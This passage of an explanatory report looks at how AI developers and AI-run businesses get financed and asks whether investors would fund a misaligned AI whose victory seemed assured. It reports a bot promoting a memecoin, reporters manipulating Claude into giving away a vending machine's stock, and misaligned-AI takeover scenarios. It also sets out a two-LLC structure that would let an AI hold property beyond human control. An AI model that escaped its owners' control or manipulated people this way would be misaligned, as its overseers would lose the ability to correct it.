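| Third-quarter adjusted operating result | $10.9 billion loss | about $1.9 billion profit |

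Investors became more cautious about the whole industry. Anthropic had to accept a valuation 25% lower than it had hoped for, and OpenAI one 11% lower. Smaller companies struggled too, and Firmus, an Australian data-centre company, called off its listing in October. Anthropic still raised more than it had first sought, but OpenAI raised much less than it had sought.

Anthropic's stronger results could explain this even if investors did not believe it was bound to win. At the sale price, Anthropic was valued at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with about 31 times for OpenAI. Buyers of Anthropic's listed shares could also sell them the next day, whereas OpenAI's investors may have to wait until it goes public. OpenAI had postponed its listing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited concerns about AI safety as the reason.

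Anthropic's success may still have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Suppose a pension fund limits its investment in AI developers to $10 billion. If it buys $8 billion of Anthropic's shares, it can put at most $2 billion into OpenAI, however good it thinks OpenAI is. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic's coming listing had complicated OpenAI's fundraising, but one of OpenAI's backers blamed the falling market instead. OpenAI cut its target almost three weeks before Anthropic sold any shares, so by then investors could at most have been saving money for the listing.

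A successful listing can also help rivals by giving investors a public price to compare them with. A report about OpenAI's ambitious plans for revenue and investment helped AI shares rise on 1 December, according to trend's *US-Börsen* (2026). Weinberg quotes analysts and investors who predict that OpenAI and other start-ups will have more trouble going public after Anthropic raised so much money. One test would be whether funds that bought many of Anthropic's shares invest less in OpenAI's eventual listing than similar funds that bought few.

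### How the feedback runs backwards

When a company's share price falls, both selling shares and borrowing can become more expensive. Suppose a company wants to build a $10 billion data centre by borrowing $8 billion and raising $2 billion from shareholders. The data centre would earn $1 billion a year after running costs and wear.

| | Interest at 8% | Interest at 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to lenders each year | $640 million | $880 million |
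| Left for shareholders | $360 million | $120 million |
| Return on the shareholders' $2 billion | 18% | 6% |

At 11%, the shareholders could earn almost as much from safe government bonds, so the company cancels the project. The chip maker loses an order, and the AI developer that would have rented the data centre has less computing power. The developer may have to turn away customers or delay its next model. Its revenue disappoints, share prices fall again, and lenders become even more cautious.

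The first step of this process happened in the autumn. Nvidia's share price nearly halved between 6 October and its November low, according to Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*.

Borrowing also became more expensive, which Condon attributes partly to fear of inflation and partly to the AI industry's enormous need for cash. By 1 December, the US government was paying about 5.05% to borrow for ten years, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that traders saw nearly a 90% chance that the central bank would raise interest rates the following week. Higher interest rates can both lower share prices and make loans more expensive, even if neither causes the other.

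There is less evidence of cancelled investment. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that several large technology companies announced spending below analysts' estimates at the end of October, but this doesn't show that they cancelled projects. Other companies were still making new commitments. On 1 December, the data-centre company Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease with an AI developer, and Amazon sought to borrow $13 billion through convertible notes.

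Nobody can yet tell whether the fall weakened the developers' prospects, because their latest revenue figures end in September. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, market analyst Fiona Cincotta described how that could happen. If companies build data centres more slowly, she said, Anthropic may develop more slowly, which would reduce its future revenue and valuation.

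The process is most dangerous for companies that must borrow soon. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, thought that debt-financed individual data centres and businesses serving only other AI companies were among the most vulnerable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*. Anthropic is better protected because its cash and investments in June, plus the money from the two share sales, come to about $249 billion, enough to pay for three and a half years of computing at $70 billion a year. Like Amazon after its bond sale in 2000, it could keep spending for some time after investors lost interest.

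But Anthropic's cash does not protect its suppliers. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley have organised a $63 billion venture to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027, according to AI Central. If such ventures could no longer borrow at reasonable rates, Anthropic would have to pay for more of its computing power upfront or use less.

### Why this does not settle whether AI was a bubble

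Anthropic's share price fell by about a third between its first day and 24 November, then regained nearly all of the loss within a week. The company's long-term earning power probably did not change that much so quickly. Investors may have misjudged its value at the top, at the bottom or both, but we cannot tell which from the share price alone.

Whether Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation was reasonable depends on revenue the company has not yet earned. Analysts cited by IBTimes UK forecast revenue of $52 billion in 2026 and $135 billion in 2027. If they are right, the valuation was about 11 times 2027 revenue. If 2027 revenue reaches only $70 billion, the multiple was about 21. Profit matters too, and the price of AI could fall if cheaper models become good enough for most customers.

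Common measures of whether shares are expensive disagree. In mid-November, American shares cost about 40 times their average profits over the previous decade, a level they had exceeded only around the dot-com crash. Two weeks later, The Business Times put the S&P 500 at about 17 times expected profits, the lowest since 2023. Shares look expensive if future profits resemble past ones and much cheaper if the forecasts are right, but a bubble could have inflated the forecasts too.

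Taylor said "We're in a bubble" the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. He also said the industry was creating real value and still lacked computing power, which can be true even in a bubble. The fall in November is weak evidence about AI's future profits because its causes included an election and the departure of one company's chief executive. The recovery is no better as evidence, since the same executive's return helped start it.

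## 2024 to 2026: money given to AI agents and AI-run businesses

Anthropic's investors funded a company that people run. Since 2024, a few people have also given money to AI agents, AI systems that can take actions such as posting messages or ordering goods, and to businesses that such agents manage. These cases are closer to financing an AI-run enterprise, but headlines often exaggerate them. How close they come depends on who legally owned the money or the business, who could stop the AI, what the funders could expect in return, and whether they paid because they thought the AI would win.

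### Truth Terminal and the coin it did not create

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave an AI $50,000, but the AI did not create the cryptocurrency that popular accounts say it then launched. The coin was worth hundreds of millions of dollars soon after its launch.

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, built Truth Terminal, a bot that posted jokes and musings on X. According to The Information, the bot had only a few dozen followers until Andreessen began chatting with it there in the summer of 2024.

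The bot then asked Andreessen for $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust its model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for "a little bit of financial security", according to Squiffs in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. The bot also described a token it might launch, which only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. On 9 July, Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a digital wallet address the bot had posted. It was a one-time grant, so he received no shares and no right to repayment.

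In October, somebody else created a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, as a joke about the bot's posts. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly because an internet joke has caught on. Traders who already owned GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it, and the bot publicly endorsed the coin and kept promoting it. The Information reports that Ayrey had not prompted the bot to do so.

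The total market value of GOAT coins rose from about $4,000 at launch to more than $500 million ten days later. McGrath reported in *Ew* (2024) that it peaked at $1.3 billion in November and had fallen about 61%, to $510 million, by 19 December.

Buyers could resell their coins, but the coins gave them no share of Truth Terminal's income and no say in what it did. Their money went to whoever sold them the coins, so a higher price could raise money for the bot only if its wallet held coins to sell.

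Squiffs describes the account as entirely controlled by AI. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* contradicts this, reporting that Ayrey admitted the bot was only partly autonomous and often relied on human judgement. Protos also treats Ayrey as the legal owner of the bot's assets, though it does not state who held the private key, the secret code needed to spend from the wallet. Even if the bot could spend the bitcoin itself, Ayrey could have stopped it by changing its code or shutting it down.

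According to Protos, Andreessen knew he was donating to Ayrey and played up the bot's independence as a joke. The GOAT buyers were more like the players in Keynes's beauty contest, because they only had to expect other people to want the coin.

The grant may have mattered less for the money than for the attention Andreessen's posts brought to an obscure bot, much as a first gift on Kickstarter attracted other donors. GOAT also weakens the argument that no one would finance an AI without an enforceable claim, since people sometimes buy an asset that gives them no such claim if they hope to resell it. An AI that issued and promoted its own coin might raise money from traders who expected nothing from the AI itself, much as AMC raised money from small investors. But this money can disappear as soon as people lose interest.

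### Skyfall's three businesses

Skyfall AI, a start-up in San Francisco, has bought three small online businesses and put an AI system called Steve-001 in charge of their daily work. Two of Skyfall's founders started Maluuba, an AI company that Microsoft bought in 2017.

Steve is a network of agents that handle tasks such as marketing and engineering. It uses a computer model of each business to compare possible actions. For example, it could estimate whether a cheap advertising campaign that attracts many visitors would sell less than one aimed at likely buyers. It then compares the actual results with its forecast and changes its plan.

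Steve can also rewrite its own code and working rules. In *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a website update that stalled because a growth agent and an engineering agent kept handing the job back to each other. Steve changed its rules so that a coordinating agent would settle such disputes.

Software checks each of Steve's decisions against the owner's rules, which determine whether Steve may act, must notify the owner, must wait for approval, or cannot proceed. For example, an owner might let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones. The same rules apply when Steve changes its own code.

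In July 2026, Skyfall AI planned to leave people only legal and regulatory work, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). The system Skyfall launched in November gives people a larger role. Skyfall called the businesses autonomous in its announcement, but wrote that a human owner sets their direction and makes the critical decisions.

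| Business | Time under Steve by 9 November | Result reported by Skyfall |
|---|---|---|
| First | More than two months | Monthly revenue up 127.7% over the latest quarter |
| Second | More than two months | Revenue stable after five years of decline, but 3% below its level at purchase |
| Third | One week | Too early to report |

All these figures come from Skyfall, which has not named the businesses. Its announcement included no dollar amounts, so the first business might have gone from $1,000 a month to $2,277 or from $100,000 to $227,700. It also left out profits and the cost of running the agents. If Steve had managed the first business for just over two months, a full-quarter comparison would also include some growth from before it took over.

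The second result, steady revenue, may be more encouraging than it looks, because the business had been shrinking for years. But without similar businesses run by human managers for comparison, nobody can tell how much Steve contributed to either result. In Skyfall's earlier test, a simulated theme park, human players did several times better than the leading AI agents.

Skyfall owns the businesses and can remove Steve. Skyfall's investors, which include Fidelity and several venture capital firms, hold shares in a start-up with human managers. One of them, NextView, says "inevitable" was one of three words it kept coming back to when explaining its investment, but it also describes the plan to run a business as a test that might fail. Skyfall has set aside another $2 million to buy five more start-ups.

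### What an agent can and cannot do to set up a company

A person who does not want to buy a business can have an agent start one. Naïve, a company in Palo Alto, sells tools that connect AI agents to the services a new business needs. Naïve's *Introducing /formation* describes how a customer's agent can set up a limited liability company (LLC), a type of company whose owners are generally not responsible for its debts:

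1. Each founder completes an online identity check.
2. The agent submits a proposed name, a US state, an industry code and a description of the business.
3. The customer pays a $249 fee.
4. The agent orders the filing, and Doola, a firm that specialises in forming companies, sends the documents to the state.
5. The agent can then arrange an email address, a website address and payment cards for the new company.

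An agent can do most of the paperwork, but a person still has to prove their identity and pay. Customers can also give an agent a budget and choose which actions need their approval, according to SiliconANGLE's *Naïve bags $28.5M in funding to automate the creation and day-to-day running* (2026). Like any other LLC, the business has legal owners, who must transfer their ownership to sell it. Delaware is considering a type of company that an AI could manage, according to Harvard Business Services' *Delaware Is Considering a New Kind of AI Company*, so the law may change.

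Naïve suggests giving each AI business its own LLC, and even creating a disposable one for a risky experiment. This protects the owner but should worry anyone who gives the company credit. If an LLC with $2,000 in the bank owes a supplier $50,000, the supplier may win in court and still recover only $2,000. A careful supplier would ask for payment in advance or a guarantee from the owner, so that it does not have to trust the AI to repay a debt.

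In August 2026, Naïve raised $28.5 million in a round led by Nexus Venture Partners. The investors bought a stake in a company that sells tools for running businesses with AI, and it can earn money from many customers even if most of their businesses fail. Naïve has attracted more than 30,000 developers and claims annualized revenue in the low tens of millions of dollars. Those figures suggest that people want to try running businesses with AI, but they don't show whether the businesses are profitable.

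Other companies offer something similar. NanoCorp promises to run a tiny business, including its website, payments and sales emails, without human intervention, according to Journal du Net's *NanoCorp* (2026).

### Did Lyzr's agent raise $100 million?

In 2026, Lyzr, which sells software for building AI agents, used one of its own agents to help find investors. The company told reporters that the agent had answered questions from more than 130 investors and helped draft dozens of investment memos. Investors reportedly expressed about $400 million of interest in a $100 million round, at a valuation of roughly $500 million.

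Investors who express interest in a funding round have not committed to pay. On 9 July, Dina (2026), in *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round*, reported that Lyzr described the round as on track rather than closed. Two days later, Chowdhry (2026) reported that the round had closed after human staff stepped in to finish the deal. The two reports use different names for the agent, Agent Sam and SivaClaw. According to both, the agent did much of the early work, but neither supports the claim that an AI raised $100 million by itself.

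The investors were also offered shares in a company with human founders, rather than in a business run by the agent, and they had other reasons to want them. In March, a round led by the consulting firm Accenture had valued Lyzr at $250 million, five times its valuation the previous October, according to Bloomberg's *Agentic AI Startup Lyzr Raises Funds at $250 Million Valuation* (2026). Using the agent was also good advertising, because investors could try the product while deciding whether to invest.

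### The shops are losing money

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, opened a shop called Andon Market in April 2026 to test whether an AI could run it. The company gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chooses the goods, sets the prices, plans the shifts and interviews job applicants. It also found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

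After about five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, while Luna had estimated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. Andon Labs had spent another $20,000 or so on the AI itself, about as much as the shop's total revenue.

Some of Luna's mistakes were basic. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and early on it ordered too many scented candles. It let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

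New shops often lose money at first, and Andon Market has no human-run copy to compare it with. When Luna predicted a profit within three months, the founders thought this was unlikely, but they hoped that better AI models would make the shop profitable later in its three-year lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. If so, the shop could be worth its cost to the company even if it never makes a profit.

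In an Anthropic experiment, Claude ran a vending machine, using hardware that Andon Labs supplied and connected to the AI. *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated Claude into giving away the entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An investor would have to worry that someone could manipulate an AI with greater responsibilities into giving away much more.

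Better models may fix some of these problems, but a more profitable AI would not necessarily be safer. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, was pleased that Luna treated its staff kindly, but etailment reports that more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests. An owner who judged an AI manager only by its profits might therefore choose one that treats people worse.

### How far this is from financing a dominant AI

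The table compares the cases, treating Andreessen's grant separately from the purchases of GOAT.

| Case | Who held legal title | Who could stop the AI | What funders could expect | Did they pay because they expected the AI to win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal's grant | Ayrey, according to Protos | Ayrey | No financial return | Probably not |
| GOAT | Each buyer owned coins | Ayrey could stop the bot but not the coin | A chance to resell the coins | They needed only to expect a higher price |
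| Skyfall | Skyfall | Skyfall | Shares in Skyfall | They hoped the technology would succeed |
| Naïve | The owners of each new company | Those owners | Shares in Naïve | They expected demand for its tools |
| Lyzr | Lyzr | Its managers | Shares in Lyzr | They were judging Lyzr, not an AI-run business |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Research and publicity, perhaps a later profit | No, it was an experiment |

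In every case, a person or a human-run company could switch off or replace the AI, so the funders never had to decide what a share would be worth if its owners could not remove the manager. None of the AIs was far enough ahead of its competitors to seem certain to win, and nobody knowingly funded one that was pursuing aims its makers would reject.

The sums were also tiny. Luna's budget would pay for about three and a half minutes of Anthropic's use of the Colossus 1 data centre. Naïve's funding round was about one four-thousandth of what Anthropic raised in November. People may give $50,000 to a bot as a joke or spend $100,000 on a shop for publicity, but an AI competing with the leading developers would need billions of dollars from investors who expect a return.

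These cases also provide little evidence of how business partners would treat an AI-run business. The landlord of Andon Market rented the shop to Andon Labs, which also legally employs the staff, so neither the landlord nor the workers depend on Luna to honour a contract. The painters took instructions from an AI, but they risked at most the payment for a small job. A company that spent three years building a data centre for an AI would risk far more.

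Andon Labs says Luna has also applied for credit. A bank loan to the shop based on Luna's record, without a guarantee from Andon Labs, would be better evidence of financial trust in an AI manager than any of the deals above. Even then, the bank would be lending to a shop whose owner could dismiss Luna at any time.

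## Would investors finance an AI-run enterprise because its victory seemed assured?

The AI-run businesses funded so far don't test this question, so any answer has to rely on published scenarios, calculations about such an investment, and older cases of people entrusting money to a power that no court could control.

### What three scenarios assume about money

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. It starts with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Companies that use it sparingly fall behind, so the rest hand over more and more work, and within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all the staff. Meanwhile, people enjoy plentiful, cheap goods. By the time they realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend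 on the companies too much to shut them down.

The companies are profitable, so no AI has to trick anyone into funding them. But their shareholders don't really know what they own, because each company's true objective lies in a large network of parameters that nobody can interpret. Even board members cannot tell whether the company is serving people or merely appeasing them. In one version of the story, some countries relax their rules to attract these companies, and stricter countries must follow or lose importance. Investors could then invest elsewhere even if their own government objected.

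A company whose software worked faithfully for its shareholders would have no obvious reason to stop paying them. Perhaps the software was never faithful, or perhaps each board stopped checking the software's decisions because the checks slowed the company down. In the second case, shareholders might have watched and approved every step.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that investors have a strong incentive to move money from businesses that depend on people to businesses that depend on AI, because AI can work without rest and a firm can copy it for the price of computing power. Expectations can speed this up. If people think AI will soon do most accounting, fewer of them train as accountants and firms invest in AI instead, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

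Investors in this scenario may know that AI makes the decisions, and may profit from it for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people live comfortably on income from capital or on government payments but no longer influence what the economy produces. In a harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

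*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Investors could interrupt that progress, because an industry that needs new money every year faces the financing risk Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf described, however good its technology is.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, comes closest to depicting funding feedback. A fictional developer called OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and stays three to nine months ahead of its rivals. They pour money into giant data centres of their own to keep up. The stock market rises 30% in 2026, with OpenBrain and Nvidia among the leaders. At that point investors are buying shares in a human-run company, whose AI develops aims of its own only later and in secret. When a leaked memo reveals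 the problem, a small committee of company and government officials decides whether to keep using the AI, and shareholders have no say. The committee keeps using it in the darker of the scenario's two endings.

According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Until then, it would need human suppliers and customers.

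These stories describe how money might reach a misaligned AI while investors think they are funding something else. Nobody in them knowingly buys a share in an enterprise that such an AI controls.

### The investor's calculation

Suppose an investor does know, or at least suspects, that an AI controls the enterprise. She puts in $1. Let p be the chance that the enterprise becomes dominant, and h the chance that it then honours her claim and pays her R dollars. If it honours nothing, she gets nothing. If it never becomes dominant, she recovers L dollars. On average she can expect

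p·h·R + (1 − p)·L

If p is 0.9, R is 10 and L is 0.2, this comes to 9h + 0.02, which is more than the $1 she invested only if h is above about 11%.

An 11% chance of honesty is enough when the payoff is tenfold, but such a payoff is hard to square with an assured victory. If investors all expect the enterprise to win, they will bid up its price until there is little left to gain. The table keeps L at 0.2 and shows how much trust the investor needs at different prices.

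| Chance of dominance | Payoff for each $1 | Investing pays if h is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 | 9% |
| 90% | $10 | 11% |
| 90% | $3 | 36% |
| 90% | $1.50 | 73% |
| 99% | $1.20 | 84% |

A delay in payment also raises the h she needs. In the second row, it rises from 11% to about 29% if the money arrives after ten years and she could have earned 10% a year elsewhere.

So far h has been independent of p, but an enterprise's power may affect both. Suppose one enterprise has a 50% chance of winning and would still answer to the courts afterwards, so h is 95%. With a payoff of $10, her dollar is worth $4.85 on average. Another enterprise has a 90% chance of winning because it can outmanoeuvre everyone, including the courts, so h is only 5%. Her dollar is then worth $0.47 on average, which makes the more likely winner the worse investment.

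Mild suspicion, however, would deter the investor only if the payoff were low. If she sees a 20% chance that the AI is beyond its owners' control, and puts her probability of being paid at 5% in that case and 95% otherwise, her overall probability, h, is 77%. That is enough at a payoff of $3 but not at $1.20. Such an enterprise might therefore find it easier to raise money early, at a low valuation, than later, when its success looks certain.

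The calculation also assumes that a dollar she doesn't invest is safe. If a winner that ignored her claim would take her savings too, staying out protects her much less. Her uninvested dollar is then worth 0.9h + 0.1 on average, and investing is worth more whenever h is above about 1%. Someone convinced that the AI will win anyway, and that no property is safe if it turns out badly, has almost no financial reason to refuse, though she could still spend the dollar today.

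### Lending to governments that cannot be forced to pay

Lenders to foreign governments have long faced a version of this problem, since courts have little power to make a country pay. In *Debt with Potential Repudiation* (1981), the economists Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz suggested that governments repay so that they can borrow again. In their model, a country borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. Lenders permanently cut off any country that defaults, so the country repays as long as future credit is worth more to it than the money it owes. If access to credit is worth $5 billion a year and the government discounts the future at 10%, that access is worth $50 billion today, and lenders who understand this will not let the government owe more than that.

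Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff identified a flaw in this argument in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1989). A government that owes $50 billion could keep the money, invest it abroad and draw on it in bad years, and would no longer need its old lenders. If a country can save and insure itself on fair terms, the threat of losing its reputation as a borrower cannot support any lending. Creditors need another way to enforce repayment, such as the power to seize the country's assets or disrupt its trade.

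An AI-run enterprise would care most about its reputation while it was still building data centres and needed new loans. Its early backers would expect their reward once it was dominant, when it would probably have more money than it could borrow. Paying them might cost it very little, and it might do so if it had learned to keep promises or still wanted people's cooperation. But it would not necessarily pay them just because it could afford to, and investors would have to guess at aims they cannot observe.

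A cautious lender could make a two-year loan that came due while the enterprise still depended on courts and suppliers, so that she would not have to rely on its goodwill after it won. She would earn ordinary interest instead of a share of the gains from victory. The enterprise could fund itself with many such loans, but it would have to keep renewing them and might fail if lenders became afraid to renew.

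The comparison with governments is too pessimistic in one way, because an AI-run enterprise would start out subject to the law, whereas a state is largely beyond the reach of foreign courts. It is too optimistic in other ways. Many governments repay, and those that default can often borrow again later, but governments need foreign trade, and their own banks and citizens may hold much of the debt. A dominant AI might not have these reasons to repay. Governments also sell bonds with fixed payments, so a default is obvious, whereas an enterprise that owed investors a share of its profits could cheat them by reporting low profits.

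### German shares in 1933

In *Betting on Hitler*, Ferguson and Voth (2008) studied how investors reacted when the Nazi party took power and began to remove the legal limits on its rule. They collected monthly share prices for 751 firms on the Berlin stock exchange. They counted a firm as connected if its managers or supervisors had given money to the party or its leaders, or had helped it politically at a crucial moment, for example by petitioning the president to make Hitler chancellor. The 115 connected firms included many of the largest and made up more than half of the market's value.

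Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Between 10 January and 10 March, shares in connected firms rose by about 7%, while other shares barely moved. The two groups had risen by similar amounts in the previous two months. Ferguson and Voth compared connected firms with similar unconnected ones and found an advantage of about 8%, which hardly changed when they accounted for which firms the army considered useful for making weapons.

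Most of the gain came after 10 February. By 10 March the government had suspended civil liberties and won a majority with its allies, so investors could see it was likely to last. Connected firms had also gained in the summer of 1932, when the Nazis seemed close to office, and then lost about half of that gain when the negotiations failed. Investors seem to have paid more for firms' links to the party as its victory looked more certain.

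Some business leaders gave the Nazi party money knowing that it meant to end democracy. On 20 February 1933, Hitler told a group of them that private enterprise and democracy were incompatible. Hermann Göring, one of his ministers, added that the coming election would surely be the last for ten years and probably for a hundred. The group then pledged three million Reichsmarks to a campaign fund.

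Later events are a warning about h. From December 1934, the regime limited the cash dividends that companies could pay, generally to 6%, and made them put any excess into public loans. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate and one of the party's earliest rich supporters, broke with Hitler in 1939 and fled, and the state confiscated his property. The stock market was also slow to react to the danger facing Jewish-owned firms. Their shares fell clearly behind only when Ferguson and Voth included April and May 1933, after a nationwide boycott of Jewish shops had begun, and even that result was statistically weak.

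The parallel with financing an AI is loose, because the Nazi party was not selling shares in itself. Someone who bought a steel company's shares on the exchange gave the Nazis no money and had a claim on a company with human managers. The regime also depended on that company for rearmament. The study is a better guide to how investors might treat chip makers and cloud companies with ties to a winning AI than to whether they would finance the AI itself. Investors bid up AMD and Oracle in a similar way after news of deals with OpenAI. An AI might stop needing such partners if it learned to make its own chips.

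### People who don't need the winner to pay

An investor who plans to sell soon can ignore h if she expects the next buyer to ignore it too. People who bought GOAT, the coin that Truth Terminal promoted, were in this position, and so are professionals who knowingly ride a bubble.

Somebody must own the shares on the day the enterprise becomes dominant and escapes the law. If everyone knew that day would be 1 June, nobody would buy on 31 May. Nobody would then buy on 30 May in the hope of selling the next day, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Resale can support the price only while the date is uncertain or some later buyers are less suspicious than earlier ones.

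Suppliers can ignore h if they are paid in advance. A chip maker that sells $1 billion of chips, which cost it $400 million to make, earns $600 million even if the customer later turns against everyone. A cloud company that bills monthly risks one month's payment. But a company that spends $10 billion on a data centre and needs several years of rent to recover it can't ignore h, because it is in effect a lender. So is a supplier that accepts the enterprise's shares instead of cash.

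An enterprise could therefore fund much of its work without anyone trusting its promises, because traders hoping to resell would provide cash and suppliers would accept it. This probably couldn't pay for a leading AI, however. AMC's enthusiastic small investors provided about $1.55 billion in five months, while Anthropic owed $70 billion for computing over twelve months. An AI with profitable products could make up some of the difference from its customers, who usually need it to deliver only the current month's service.

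Some backers may not want their money back. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) lists reasons a person might pay to launch a business that an algorithm would control and its founder would not own. The founder might want to support a cause, satisfy her curiosity, become famous, or avoid blame for crimes the algorithm commits. LoPucki estimated that a suitable supercomputer cost $500,000 to $1 million, which a rich individual could afford, but building a competitor to today's leading AI developers would cost many thousands of times as much.

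### Buying AI shares as insurance

People may also buy AI shares because they fear that AI will win. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Andrew Chen (2026) models the shares as insurance against losing one's job to AI. Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline, and his preface lists some of its errors.

In the model, a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI's productivity, has a small chance of happening each year. In the main example, the jump raises the whole economy's consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so they consume 25% less. Apart from normal growth, dividends from listed AI companies rise to 3.2 times their former level and dividends from other companies to 1.2 times. Because the households are poorer, they value each extra dollar about three times as much as before. They will therefore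 pay a high price beforehand for shares that do well in a singularity. The table shows share prices as multiples of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A risk of extinction makes the insurance less valuable, because nobody would be alive to collect it. The insurance is also incomplete, because households cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in AI companies that don't yet exist. If they could, most of the difference in price would disappear.

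The model assumes that AI companies will pay their dividends after the singularity, so h is 100%. If other companies always paid, AI shares would give the larger average dividend at that moment only if h were above 37.5%, because 37.5% of the AI dividend of 3.2 is 1.2, the dividend from other companies. Below that, ordinary shares would be better insurance. Chen also considers whether a government could reduce the need for insurance by taxing AI's owners and giving the money to households, but this would work only if the winner still obeyed the government.

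Investors have more reason to buy a share as insurance when AI's victory is a remote danger than when it seems assured. Suppose a dollar is worth three times as much to an investor if the enterprise wins, and that she can always keep any money she doesn't invest. With a 5% chance of victory, a payoff of $10 and L at 0.2, the share would be a bad investment for most people even if h were 100%, but she should buy it as insurance if h is above about 61%. With a 90% chance of victory, her need for insurance only lowers the required h from 10.9% to 10.3%, because she already expects the enterprise to win, and any dollar she keeps would also be worth more to her then.

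It is also unclear how many investors think this way. Chen points out that technology shares have risen faster than the rest of the market since 2015, which fits the model, but rising profits could also explain this.

### Why one investor's refusal changes nothing

Suppose 100 million people can each invest $1,000 in an enterprise whose AI they believe is misaligned. Their $100 billion would raise the enterprise's chance of dominance from 10% to 90%, with each $1,000 adding the same amount. If the enterprise wins, each person suffers harm worth $1 million. Each investor expects to make $200 by reselling her shares in time.

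One person's $1,000 investment raises the chance of disaster by 0.8 millionths of a percentage point, which costs her less than a cent on average. She gains $200, so she invests. If every investor reasons this way, each gains $200 and loses $800,000 on average. They all understood the situation correctly, and no one of them could have prevented the result by staying out.

The ten investors who each had $1 billion all wanted their project to succeed, so none would have broken an agreement to invest together. Here the investors need an agreement not to invest, and each could make $200 by breaking it. Only something that binds everyone, such as a law, would solve the problem.

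People who buy such shares may also vote to stop the enterprise. In another example from Chen's model, more cautious households would give up 1% of their consumption forever to block AI development, even though a singularity is more than twice as likely to help them as to harm them. Chen acknowledges that the general result behind this example is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. Still, the example shows why high demand for AI shares would be poor evidence that the public wanted AI to win.

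A large investor cannot treat its influence as negligible. A fund that supplied $10 billion of the $100 billion would raise the chance of dominance by eight percentage points, so its managers and clients would have a selfish reason to care about the AI's goals. AI developers raise much of their money from a few large backers, but those backers may still conclude that if they declined, a rival fund would take their place.

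### Can an AI have a company of its own?

In most countries, software is property and cannot own anything. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 and 2015 that anyone can get around this in the United States by using limited liability companies (LLCs). LoPucki sets out the version that he considers workable:

1. A person creates two LLCs, A and B. The operating agreement of each, which is its rulebook, requires it to follow an AI's decisions.
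2. She makes A a member, or part-owner, of B, and B a member of A.
3. She withdraws from both.

Each company then has one member, as the law requires, but no human owns or controls either company. Through them, the AI could hold property, sign contracts, open bank accounts, sue, and create more companies for other AIs.

Bayern had also claimed that an LLC could exist with no members. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that the laws Bayern relied on allow this only for short periods, and LoPucki agrees that the claim is questionable. The two-company version is meant to avoid that objection. Others doubt that courts would accept any such arrangement, because it is so unfamiliar to lawyers, because judges might fear a robot takeover, or because the law exists to protect human beings. Bayern rejects these objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). An investor could not be sure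 which side a judge would take.

Bayern sees little danger in companies with no human in charge, because an AI could do almost everything they allow with the help of one willing person or ordinary company. LoPucki thinks they would be worse than companies a human controls, for three reasons. Almost any human controller would refuse to do some things. Prison and the disapproval of friends can deter a person but not an algorithm. And an algorithm could copy itself into new companies, some of which can be formed in an hour for $70. He expects companies with no human in charge to do best in crime, where these differences help them most.

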